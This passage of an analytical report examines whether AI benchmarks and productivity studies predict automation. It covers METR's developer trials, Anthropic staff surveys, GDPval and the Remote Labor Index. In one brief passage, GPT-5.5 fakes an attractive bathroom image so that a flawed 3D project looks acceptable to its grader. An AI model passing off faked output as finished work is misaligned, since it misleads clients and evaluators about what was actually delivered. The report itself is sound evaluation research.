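Leaving out a single model roughly doubles the projected time to 50%. The last row assumes that better tools produced all the other gains and could not do so again. The launch score is also sensitive to chance because it depends on only six successful projects. Even if log-odds rise steadily, sampling error in the two scores widens the seven-month estimate for reaching 50% to a range of about five to twelve months.

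A forecaster using the same method in February 2026, with 2.5% and 4.2%, would have predicted a score of about 8% in July and 50% in early 2028. Opus 4.8 scored almost exactly what that line predicted, but Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much. Five months later, the same method put the date for 50% a year earlier.

The July scores are the latest known, so the newer line has not yet been tested in a similar way. It implies a best score of about 40% in December 2026, while a constant gain in percentage points implies about 25%. With 240 projects, the sampling error on such scores would be about three percentage points, small enough to tell the two apart. For a fair test, the evaluators should use the same tools and budget as in July or retest Fable 5 under the new conditions.

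People would also have to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while people gave it 8.3%. A log-odds line starting at 2.5% would reach 50% in about five months using the judge's score, compared with fifteen using the human score. The judge ranked the models well but had trouble operating the software needed to inspect their work. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and the fault was visible only in the underlying 3D model.

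Success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer, so converting these scores into a time horizon and extrapolating that instead would not help. AI can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but it fails at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. This is a problem for forecasters who use a time horizon measured on programming tasks to predict when remote work in general will be automated, because the length of a freelance project is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it.

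### Why expert-level scores have not automated the professions

Models have passed parity with human professionals on GDPval, but employers still hire editors, compliance officers and real estate agents, three of the occupations the test covers. Slow adoption may be part of the reason, but there is reason to doubt that faster adoption would have brought actual automation in line with the test results.

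Brand and Burnham mainly criticize the tasks for being too self-contained. In all three suites they review, the AI receives one set of instructions and produces one set of results. It never has to ask what a client meant or respond to comments, and it works without knowledge of a company's policies or strategy. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. An employee who excelled at everything in GDPval but could do none of these things would not keep most office jobs.

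They therefore expect high scores to change jobs without eliminating them. Professionals would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. The review compares the suites with SWE-bench Verified, which also covers only a narrow part of an occupation.

A simple calculation shows why parity need not be a turning point even for the tasks GDPval does include. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the AI first and does the task alone if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose the task takes seven hours by hand, checking the AI's attempt takes one hour, and the attempt is usable with probability p. If the professional tries the AI only once, then

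average human time = 1 + 7 × (1 − p) hours

With the win-or-tie rate as p, human time falls from 4.7 hours at GDPval's launch to 2.8 hours at GPT-5.2 Pro's score and 2.1 hours at GPT-5.5's. It passes through about four hours at parity, without a sudden change. Even at 100%, someone would spend an hour checking the AI's work unless the employer was willing to use it unchecked. The win-or-tie rate is only a rough substitute for p, because a deliverable can lose a comparison and still be good enough to use, or win despite an error that a client would not tolerate.

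Freelance clients should react sooner than most employers, since they can give one project to AI without reorganizing anything. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Those categories don't match GDPval's occupations, and some clients may have been slow to try AI. Still, such a small fall would be surprising if a 74% win-or-tie rate meant that AI could replace three-quarters of professional work. *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI's research with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work, so some demand may be moving to new kinds of project.

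The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to freelance work than GDPval is to employment, because freelancers often receive a short brief and little background. But a score of 50% would mean only that an AI could complete half of the index's projects, which cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work where a client and a freelancer have to work out together what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could complete every project and still do worse than people on the excluded work. The extrapolation to early 2027 is therefore a forecast of a test score. A forecast for remote work would also need evidence of how well AI does on the excluded work, which the suite doesn't test.

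### A more informative suite

Brand and Burnham want suites with more complete tasks in the messy setting of real work. One way to build them would be to take every job a firm receives in a month, including those with unclear instructions, and let agents question the client and revise their work. Taking every job would also prevent designers from picking tasks because they are easy to grade or hard for AI. The most useful result for estimating when work will be automated would be the share of the firm's paid hours that no longer need a person, after accounting for time spent on instructions, checking and repairs. Forecasters would know what 90% meant on that scale, which is the main thing missing from current suites.

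Results weighted by time or price can differ greatly from a count of tasks. Manus completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects at launch, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total value. A count of tasks also leaves out the cost of running the AI. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 allowed for every attempt, each accepted project would cost about $950 on average, more than the $633 that freelancers charged. The real cost was presumably lower, since the evaluators set the limit so that most attempts would stay under it.

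Such a suite would need a human baseline like the one in METR's merge study. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index reports how often evaluators would accept a second professional's work as at least equal to the first's. Without that figure, nobody knows what score a competent person would get, and even good freelancers might not reach 90%. Evaluators should also rerun at least one old model whenever they change the tools, and keep most of the tasks private.

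Newer suites come closer to measuring real-world automation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, added a version of AutomationBench with a private test set to its index in September 2026. AutomationBench tests whether agents can automate workflows, not just produce single documents. In the launch results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, against 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, scores could soon approach the maximum. Forecasters would learn more from this rise if the suite's designers had first stated what score should let a business run those workflows without staff, and then checked whether businesses whose AI reached that score could do so.

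## How much time AI saves, and whether its users can tell

A test suite can show whether AI can produce a piece of work, but not how much time a person saves by using it. METR knows of only one study that has measured how much time AI saved people and also asked them how much they thought it had saved. The programmers in that study thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

### METR's early-2025 trial

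*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and on average they had contributed to their project for five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

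Each participant listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Participants completed 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI on 136 of them. On those they could use any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for, and most recorded their screens.

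Because METR randomized tasks and not people, it could compare each programmer's work with AI to the same programmer's work without it. The participants also had to define the tasks before learning whether they could use AI, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one task into three. METR estimated the effect with a regression:

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

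The forecast adjusts for differences in task difficulty, and e^b − 1 gives the proportional change in time. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Comparing average times without the adjustment gives 34%, because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder.

Before starting, the participants forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. After finishing, the participants estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is an uplift of 1.25. They actually worked 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it, so they had overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

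### Explanations for the slowdown

Since using AI was optional, participants who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore think over-optimism was itself one cause of the slowdown. They examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for four others as well:

- The participants knew the code so well that AI had little to add.
- AI did worse in large, complicated projects.
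- Its output was unreliable. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.
- It lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay for compatibility with old data.

The evidence counted against six explanations for the slowdown, including weak models, cheating and the choice of statistical method. Nine others remain unresolved, including inexperience with the tools. Only 44% of participants had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, and the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one person with more than 50 hours' experience got faster, perhaps because the skill takes a long time to learn, or perhaps by chance. Some participants may also have accepted working more slowly in exchange for less effort, since 69% kept using Cursor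 after the study.

The trial was too small to distinguish between 20 explanations, and it supports even weaker conclusions about individuals. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* estimated their own speed-up at anywhere from −200% to 40%. The same person admitted that, outside the study, much of the time AI saved had gone to social media while a prompt was running.

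The result does not show that AI slowed down most programmers in early 2025, or other kinds of worker. It also does not show whether people could have got more from the same tools. Later tools may well have reversed the slowdown, and METR's second experiment found signs of a speed-up.

### Why other trials found larger gains

Most earlier trials of coding assistants found that AI helped. The table uses the summaries by Becker and colleagues and by Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

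| Trial | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (2023) | Assigned: write a simple web server | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues (2024) | Assigned: a coding task at Google | 21% less time |
| Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) | Usual work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company | 55% more lines of code |
| Cui and colleagues (2025) | Usual work of nearly 5,000 programmers at three companies | 26% more completed pull requests |
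| Shen and Tamkin (2025) | Assigned: use an unfamiliar programming library | About 2 minutes saved, possibly by chance |
| Becker and colleagues (2025) | Participants' own tasks on projects they knew | 19% more time |

Most of the older trials used systems weaker than GPT-4, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. But the differences between those figures still show how much a trial's design can affect its result.

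The trials of usual work counted output, but programmers can write more code with AI without getting more work done. In METR's trial, participants took longer when they could use AI, even though they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, a difference that could be due to chance. Cui and colleagues found that a smaller share of software builds succeeded once programmers had AI, which suggests that some of the extra output was trial and error.

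Assigned tasks also tend to favour AI because they come with complete instructions and little background to learn. The web server had to pass only a few automatic tests, and nobody with years of experience on the project was going to review the code. Models had also probably been trained on many similar programs.

Familiarity with a project matters because AI can save only the time a person would otherwise have spent. Suppose a fix takes a newcomer three hours by hand and the project's maintainer one hour. With AI, both have to describe the problem, wait, and then check and repair the answer. If that takes the newcomer 90 minutes and the maintainer 70, AI doubles the newcomer's speed (an uplift of 2) but slows the maintainer down (an uplift of 0.86).

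There is some evidence for this in METR's trial, where the slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind the participants already knew well. One participant estimated that a first attempt at an unfamiliar technique would have taken three more hours without AI. But AI doesn't always save time on unfamiliar work. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were all new to the library and saved almost no time, and at Google the more experienced programmers benefited more.

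*AI and the future of work*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a pilot study of more general office skills. In it, 500 people recruited online did assigned tasks with or without a language model released in early 2025. The four tasks were designed to need no specialist knowledge. Participants with AI scored 25% more points, and 61% more points per minute, which implies that they took about a fifth less time. However, the pilot was too small to rule out that AI saved no time.

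The gains also varied by task. When participants had to explain information to someone else, AI cut their time by 42% without improving the quality. When they had to plan and prioritize work, the only task with an open-ended answer, it made no significant difference to anything AISI measured.

The work in METR's trial is closer than any assigned task to the work that matters for Automated Coder forecasts, because engineers at AI companies mostly work on large bodies of code that they know well. But those engineers now have newer models and more practice with them than the trial's participants had, so the 19% slowdown it measured is a poor estimate of how AI currently affects their speed. The trial's more lasting contribution is evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

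### Getting faster by doing less valuable work

Even someone who judges time perfectly can give a misleading answer about productivity, because AI changes which tasks are worth doing. METR (2026) distinguishes the uplift on the tasks people would have done without AI ("old tasks"), the uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it ("new tasks"), and the uplift in the value of their work. If people divide their time sensibly, then

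uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) explains this ordering with a model in which a worker with a fixed number of hours picks the most valuable mix of tasks. Measuring the time saved on the old tasks understates AI's benefit because it leaves out the gain from doing more of the tasks that AI has made faster. Using the new tasks overstates the benefit, since they include work that nobody would have done by hand.

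METR gives the example of a programmer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. A document always takes an hour. A code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The programmer therefore produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day without AI, and four of each with it. The old tasks now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67. The new tasks would have taken 24 hours by hand, an uplift of 3. If the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it has risen by a factor of 2.24.

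The gap between speed uplift and value uplift can be much wider. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on experiments, which AI doesn't speed up. With AI, the researcher now spends four of those hours on a dashboard that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The dashboard and the remaining 36 hours of experiments would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed uplift is 3.9. If the dashboard is as useful as six hours of experiments, the week is worth 42 hours of experiments instead of 40, and the value uplift is only 1.05.

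METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that their value has a lower limit. If someone chooses a task that AI makes 25 times faster, they must think each hour it would have taken by hand is worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of the work it displaces. But Kwa doubts that people always choose so carefully, because writing code with AI can be more fun than the alternatives.

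### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 tried to measure speed and value separately. The one question about speed had a median answer of 3, and the three questions about value had medians of 1.4 to 2. One of the value questions asked respondents how long they would need, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

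Answers to two of the value questions should have been nearly equivalent but differed noticeably, so respondents probably had no firm figure in mind. The sample also wasn't representative. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

METR's median respondent put value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every seven months. A rise from 1 to 1.5 in the second year would imply a doubling time of around 20 months. If the gain instead doubled every five months from March 2026, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding speed, uplift would be over 6 by March 2027. The people using the tools expected much less, although they were forecasting value, not speed, and their memory of 2025 may be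 unreliable.

METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other group. They knew about the early-2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made them more realistic. Knowing about the trial could also have made them too cautious, or their work may offer fewer opportunities to benefit from AI.

METR then examined the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change in value. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't match what it thought agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two. METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims of a tenfold increase in value, but these cases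 are little evidence of whether typical answers were too high.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Among surveys, Anthropic's matter most to forecasts of the Automated Coder because its staff use some of the most capable models before the public does. The much-quoted rise from 1.25 to 4 also comes from these surveys.

| Period described | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.2, average |
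| August 2025 | The same 132 | 1.5, average |
| September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave a number | 1.25, median |
| Early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 130 people in a Slack poll | 4, geometric mean |

In the survey of 132 people, which Anthropic (2025) describes in the most detail, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that 27% of this assisted work would not have happened without it. This additional work made up about 16% of everything they did, so the speedup from AI could differ considerably from the value it added. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Anthropic acknowledged METR's finding that programmers overestimate their gains, but noted that its staff tended not to give Claude the kinds of tasks METR's participants had struggled with. That may have reduced the error in its staff's estimates, although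 METR's participants were also free to work without AI.

The starting point of 1.25 comes from the survey in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The six numerical answers, all from heavy Claude Code users, were gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. According to METR, the surveys for the next two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, also had fewer than 20 respondents each.

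The figure of 4 came from a broader group, and possibly from a different question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says there was almost no public information about what the poll asked or how long people spent answering. "Productivity uplift" could mean how much slower last week's tasks would have been without AI, or how much faster everyone would have to work to make up for losing it, and those numbers can be very different. The type of average is also unclear, since the AI Futures Project calls it a geometric mean and Kwa calls it a median.

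The type of average matters little. Going from 1.25 to 4 in seven months means the gain doubled about every 2 months. Starting from 1.35, the geometric mean of the six early answers, gives 2.3 months. The 132-person survey is closer in size to the later poll, and starting from its average of 1.5 gives about three months. Neither correction shows whether the two groups of staff were judging the same thing, or whether they judged it correctly.

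### When exaggeration distorts the trend

The AI Futures Project's argument that steady exaggeration leaves the growth rate intact depends on the form the exaggeration takes. If the true gain at time t is g(t), staff must always report k times as much:

reported gain = k × g(t)

If staff always overstate the gain from AI by the same factor, k, the error affects the estimated level of the gain but not its growth rate. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that AI was speeding up research engineering at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.75 when staff were reporting a factor of 4. The true gain would then be 0.75 and the reported gain 3, so k would be 4. A forecaster who took the survey at face value would be two doublings too far along the trend and, at Kokotajlo's pace, would date the Automated Coder ten months too early.

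Other forecasters would react even more strongly to a true value of 4. Redwood Research's post says a real fourfold acceleration across all the staff's work would shorten its author's median forecast for the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years.

If the factor by which users overstate their gain grows over time, the trend is wrong too. For example, if the researchers in September 2025 were accurate but the staff polled in early 2026 overstated their gain fourfold, the true gain rose from 0.25 to 0.75, doubling every 4.4 months instead of every 2.

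Changes in which tasks people do with AI may have increased k. In METR's early-2025 trial, people didn't seem to change their tasks because of AI, so speed and value probably rose or fell together. By early 2026, respondents to METR's survey reported a gain of 2 in speed but only 0.4 to 1 in value. If people think about speed when asked about productivity, their answers may have gone within a year from matching the gain in value to overstating it by a factor of two to five. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents answer this way. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison involves different people and self-reported value, but the gap between speed and value should widen as AI makes more low-value work quick to do.

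Exaggeration can also make the reported trend slower than the true one. Suppose staff overstate their whole uplift, rather than just the gain, by a constant factor of 1.2. Reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4 would then correspond to true uplifts of about 1.04 and 3.33, and the true gain would have doubled every 1.2 months. METR's trial fits this pattern better than it fits exaggeration proportional to the gain, because its participants reported a gain of 0.25 when they had actually lost speed, and multiplying a loss by a positive constant can't produce a gain. The project's argument therefore needs the exaggeration to be proportional to the gain, which the only paired measurement doesn't support.

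### Measuring the exaggeration

To find k, researchers need to measure and ask about the same quantity, for the same people and the same work. They need to do this at least twice to find out whether k is growing. A company could repeat METR's design every six months, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and asking participants afterwards how much time it had saved. The wording of the question should stay the same, and each round should include some people from the previous one.

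METR's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 8%, so two trials of the same size would probably be enough to detect an increase in the overstatement of speed from a factor of 1.5 to 2, provided the self-reports added little error. Measuring the doubling time of a small gain would take many more tasks, because an error of 8 percentage points is large when the true gain is only 25%.

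Measuring value is harder, since people need time to rearrange their work around the tools they have. METR suggests taking away some respondents' AI access for a month to learn what the tools are worth to them. A company that removed access at random could also ask managers to rate each month's work, ideally without telling them who had used AI, and compare the ratings with what staff had claimed. The managers might still guess from the volume of work, so they should judge what the team achieved rather than how much code it wrote.

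## Whether field trials still describe current AI systems

METR followed its early-2025 trial with another on newer tools. By then many programmers disliked working without AI, and enough of them found ways to avoid doing so that METR does not trust the result.

### METR's second experiment

The experiment began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 experienced developers working on 143 open-source projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR again decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task.

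The uplift equals 1 divided by the share of the original time that a task still takes. A task that takes 18% less time takes 0.82 of the original time, so the uplift is 1/0.82, or about 1.22.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift | Interval as uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

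Both intervals include zero effect. The change from 19% slower in the earlier trial to 18% faster is harder to attribute to chance, since it is a shift of about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are independent. But the earlier figure covers all 16 original participants, and those who returned may differ from those who didn't.

### Why METR distrusts the result

The main problem is that the experiment missed many of the developers who expected most from AI. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some others, though it thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more.

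Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows what this does to the estimate. Suppose a developer has five tasks:

| Task | By hand | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
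| A | 4 hours | 5 hours | 0.8 |
| B | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1.0 |
| C | 5 hours | 4 hours | 1.25 |
| D | 6 hours | 3 hours | 2.0 |
| E | 20 hours | 2 hours | 10.0 |

METR's regression uses the logarithm of time, so the corresponding average is the geometric mean. The average uplift across all five tasks is 1.82. It falls to 1.19 if the developer withholds task E, and to exactly 1 if the developer also withholds task D. Random assignment can't correct this selection bias, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. Collecting more tasks in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

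Further errors arose after tasks were assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks turned out harder than expected, the recorded times without AI are too short and understate AI's benefit.

Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. If three tasks would take two hours each by hand, and a developer uses three agents to finish them all in two hours, the true uplift is 3. But if the developer records two hours for each task, the measured uplift is 1.

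Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, for example by writing more or fewer tests, and some chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents.

METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound and only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown. It thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, partly because of what they said in conversation, but its first trial found that kind of evidence to be wrong. Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves them time either, since most participants in that trial kept using the AI editor after it had slowed them down.

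### Whether developers know which tasks AI speeds up

Withholding tasks lowers the estimate only if developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most. If their guesses were no better than chance, they would be withholding tasks roughly at random, and the average would stay about right.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) partly tests METR's explanation by reanalysing its data. It estimates that AI cut task times by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast, before assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. So the forecasts seem to contain some information, as METR's explanation requires. The evidence is weak because the author chose the one-hour cut-off partly for the large difference it produced, gave no margins of error, and could not separate large expected savings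 from long tasks, which tend to go together.

Savings also varied between developers. TFD put the largest saving for any one person at 25%, using a model that pulls individual estimates towards the group average. This is sensible with only about 14 tasks per developer, but it may hide much larger gains for some people.

TFD also tried to gauge the effect of selection by assuming that half the data were missing and resembled the most favourable results in the sample. That raised the overall time saving to about 20%, an uplift of 1.25. But the missing tasks may have been far more favourable than anything in the sample. METR says that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but even a small minority of very favourable tasks can raise the average substantially. If one task in ten were missing, and each was like the one that took 20 hours by hand and 2 with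 AI, adding them back would raise the average uplift from 1.06 to 1.33.

### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Even a trial with perfect cooperation describes the systems its participants used. If time horizons double every d months, then the systems in a study that is a months old had this share of the current horizon:

share = 2^(−a/d)

At the four-month pace, each year of a study's age means three doublings. The table applies the formula to four studies, measuring age from roughly the middle of each period of use to November 2026.

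| Study | When people used the AI | Age | Share of current horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February to June 2025 | 19 months | 1/27 |
| Biology trial | Summer 2025 | 16 months | 1/16 |
| METR's second experiment | August 2025 to early 2026 | 12 months | 1/8 |
| Epoch AI's Codex analysis, latest quarter | April to June 2026 | 6 months | about 1/3 |

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, warns that a trial can take two years or more from planning to final measurement, and that the model may no longer be available by then. If the benchmark measure doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years, so the tested model would be at 1/64 of the current level when a two-year trial ends.

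Forecasters have no established way to convert an eightfold change in horizon into a change in uplift, which need not also be eightfold. They could instead assume that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding at AI companies. The returning developers' gain of 0.22 would then become about 1.2 after a year, for an uplift of 2.2. The top of their confidence interval would become an uplift of 4.2, while the bottom would still be a slowdown. But this adjustment takes its starting point from the old trial and its growth rate from the forecast that the trial was supposed to test, so only another trial can show whether the trend continued.

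The biology trial shows how the delay arises even when researchers move fairly fast. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the organization gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The hardest measure was completing all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed them all, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (roughly five people).

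AI did seem to help somewhat with individual steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that it made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models had scored well on biology benchmarks, so the trial is another case of field results that were weaker than benchmark scores would suggest. The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after participants had finished, and the companies had released newer models by then.

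Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, called it a "mid-2025 snapshot" in a post for METR (2026). He values it partly for the internet-only group, because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. That group's result should stay useful longer than the comparison with AI, since novices' unaided abilities change more slowly than models do. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, he recommends running such trials every six months and says the main obstacle is finding good people to organize them, not money. If each trial still took six months to publish, the newest result would always be between six months and a year old.

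### What people who run these studies recommend

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the same difficulties in fields from cybersecurity to law. For the paper, researchers led by the think tank RAND interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies of language models. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so most or all came before METR's second experiment ran into trouble.

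An AI model can change during a study without changing its name. One expert noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, although its name was the same. If a company changes a model halfway through a three-month trial, the trial measures a mixture of systems. If the same study were run six months later, participants would also be more used to AI, so a larger uplift might reflect more skilled users as well as better models.

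Control groups are also harder to maintain in AI trials than in drug trials. Patients who don't receive a drug usually can't get it elsewhere, but anyone with a browser can use a chatbot. The experts worried that participants would secretly use AI. The developers in METR's study more often stayed away or withheld tasks, which is harder to detect because it leaves no record in the data.

The experts' remedies include:

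- asking AI companies to keep a fixed version of a model available for the whole study;
- monitoring the control group, lending its members restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty afterwards to those who admit using AI;
- training participants beforehand, or recording how skilled they already are with AI;
- building shared sets of tasks, so that different teams' results are easier to compare;
- studying companies that give staff a new tool in stages.

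Fixing the model in a field trial makes it clear what the study measured, but guarantees that the result describes an older system. A shared set of tasks may favour work that is easy to measure. Staged releases, in which a company gives a tool to some staff before others, look most promising for forecasting, because the company bears most of the cost and staff do their usual work. The comparison is fair only if early access depends on something unrelated to enthusiasm, such as office location. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies one recent release, Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026.

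Only one of the 16 experts worked at an AI company, so the interviews are a poor guide to how well these remedies would work at AI companies, where forecasters of the Automated Coder most need evidence.

### METR's alternatives

METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. People who would refuse to give up AI for months might give it up for a week. This is probably the best way to keep AI enthusiasts in a trial, but a week is too short to observe people reorganizing their work around AI or repairing faults that appear later.

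Assigning all developers the same tasks would stop them from withholding the ones best suited to AI. However, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues that assigned tasks can't show whether people get more of their own work done. Assigned tasks also leave out developers' familiarity with a project, which seems to have contributed to the slowdown in METR's first trial.

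METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those facing months without AI would have more reason to leave. The estimate would also be less precise, because it would compare different people. If developers' typical speeds varied by about 40% after allowing for the difficulty of their tasks, splitting 57 developers into two groups would produce a standard error of about 11 percentage points from that variation alone, which is far too large to detect a 4% time saving.

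Observational data avoid refusals because nobody has to stop using AI. Epoch AI's study of Codex contributors covers the kind of heavy users that METR's experiment lost. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI. It spread the median estimate over the days the contributor had worked on the change, then added up each person's hours for each day.

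| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% in the first quarter comes from only two days, so late 2025 is a more reliable baseline. From then until spring 2026, the share of days containing more than 24 hours' worth of work rose about eightfold. A modest increase in productivity across all days can push many more of them over a high threshold, so this does not mean productivity rose eightfold.

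The hour estimates are also uncertain. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimates were twice as long as they should be, a "24-hour" day would contain 12 hours of ordinary work, which a determined engineer could do without AI. A constant error would matter less for the trend, but the trend could still be misleading if AI made the code longer or the project began to need larger changes. Epoch has no comparison group to rule this out.

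METR (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and published the results the following month. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as soft upper bounds, partly because the transcripts leave out work done without AI. For example, someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall. When METR asked several of the staff for their own estimates, all gave lower figures.

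The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may miss gains from running agents in parallel. But the parallel work might be less valuable, and transcripts can't show whether it is.

METR's *Notes* page listed no redesigned field trial by mid-November 2026. The investigation inside Anthropic that autumn used company data and interviews instead, and found progress running at about twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and regarded staff polls as very weak evidence. This result is much more current than any trial, but it measures progress with benchmarks, which METR acknowledged cover easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement. Before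 publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

One further design would avoid both refusal and much of the delay. Instead of comparing AI with no AI, a company could randomly assign tasks to an older or a newer model. Few developers would object to using last year's model for some of their work, and the company could repeat the trial with each major release. Multiplying the results would give a running estimate:

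uplift of new model = uplift of old model × speed of new model relative to old

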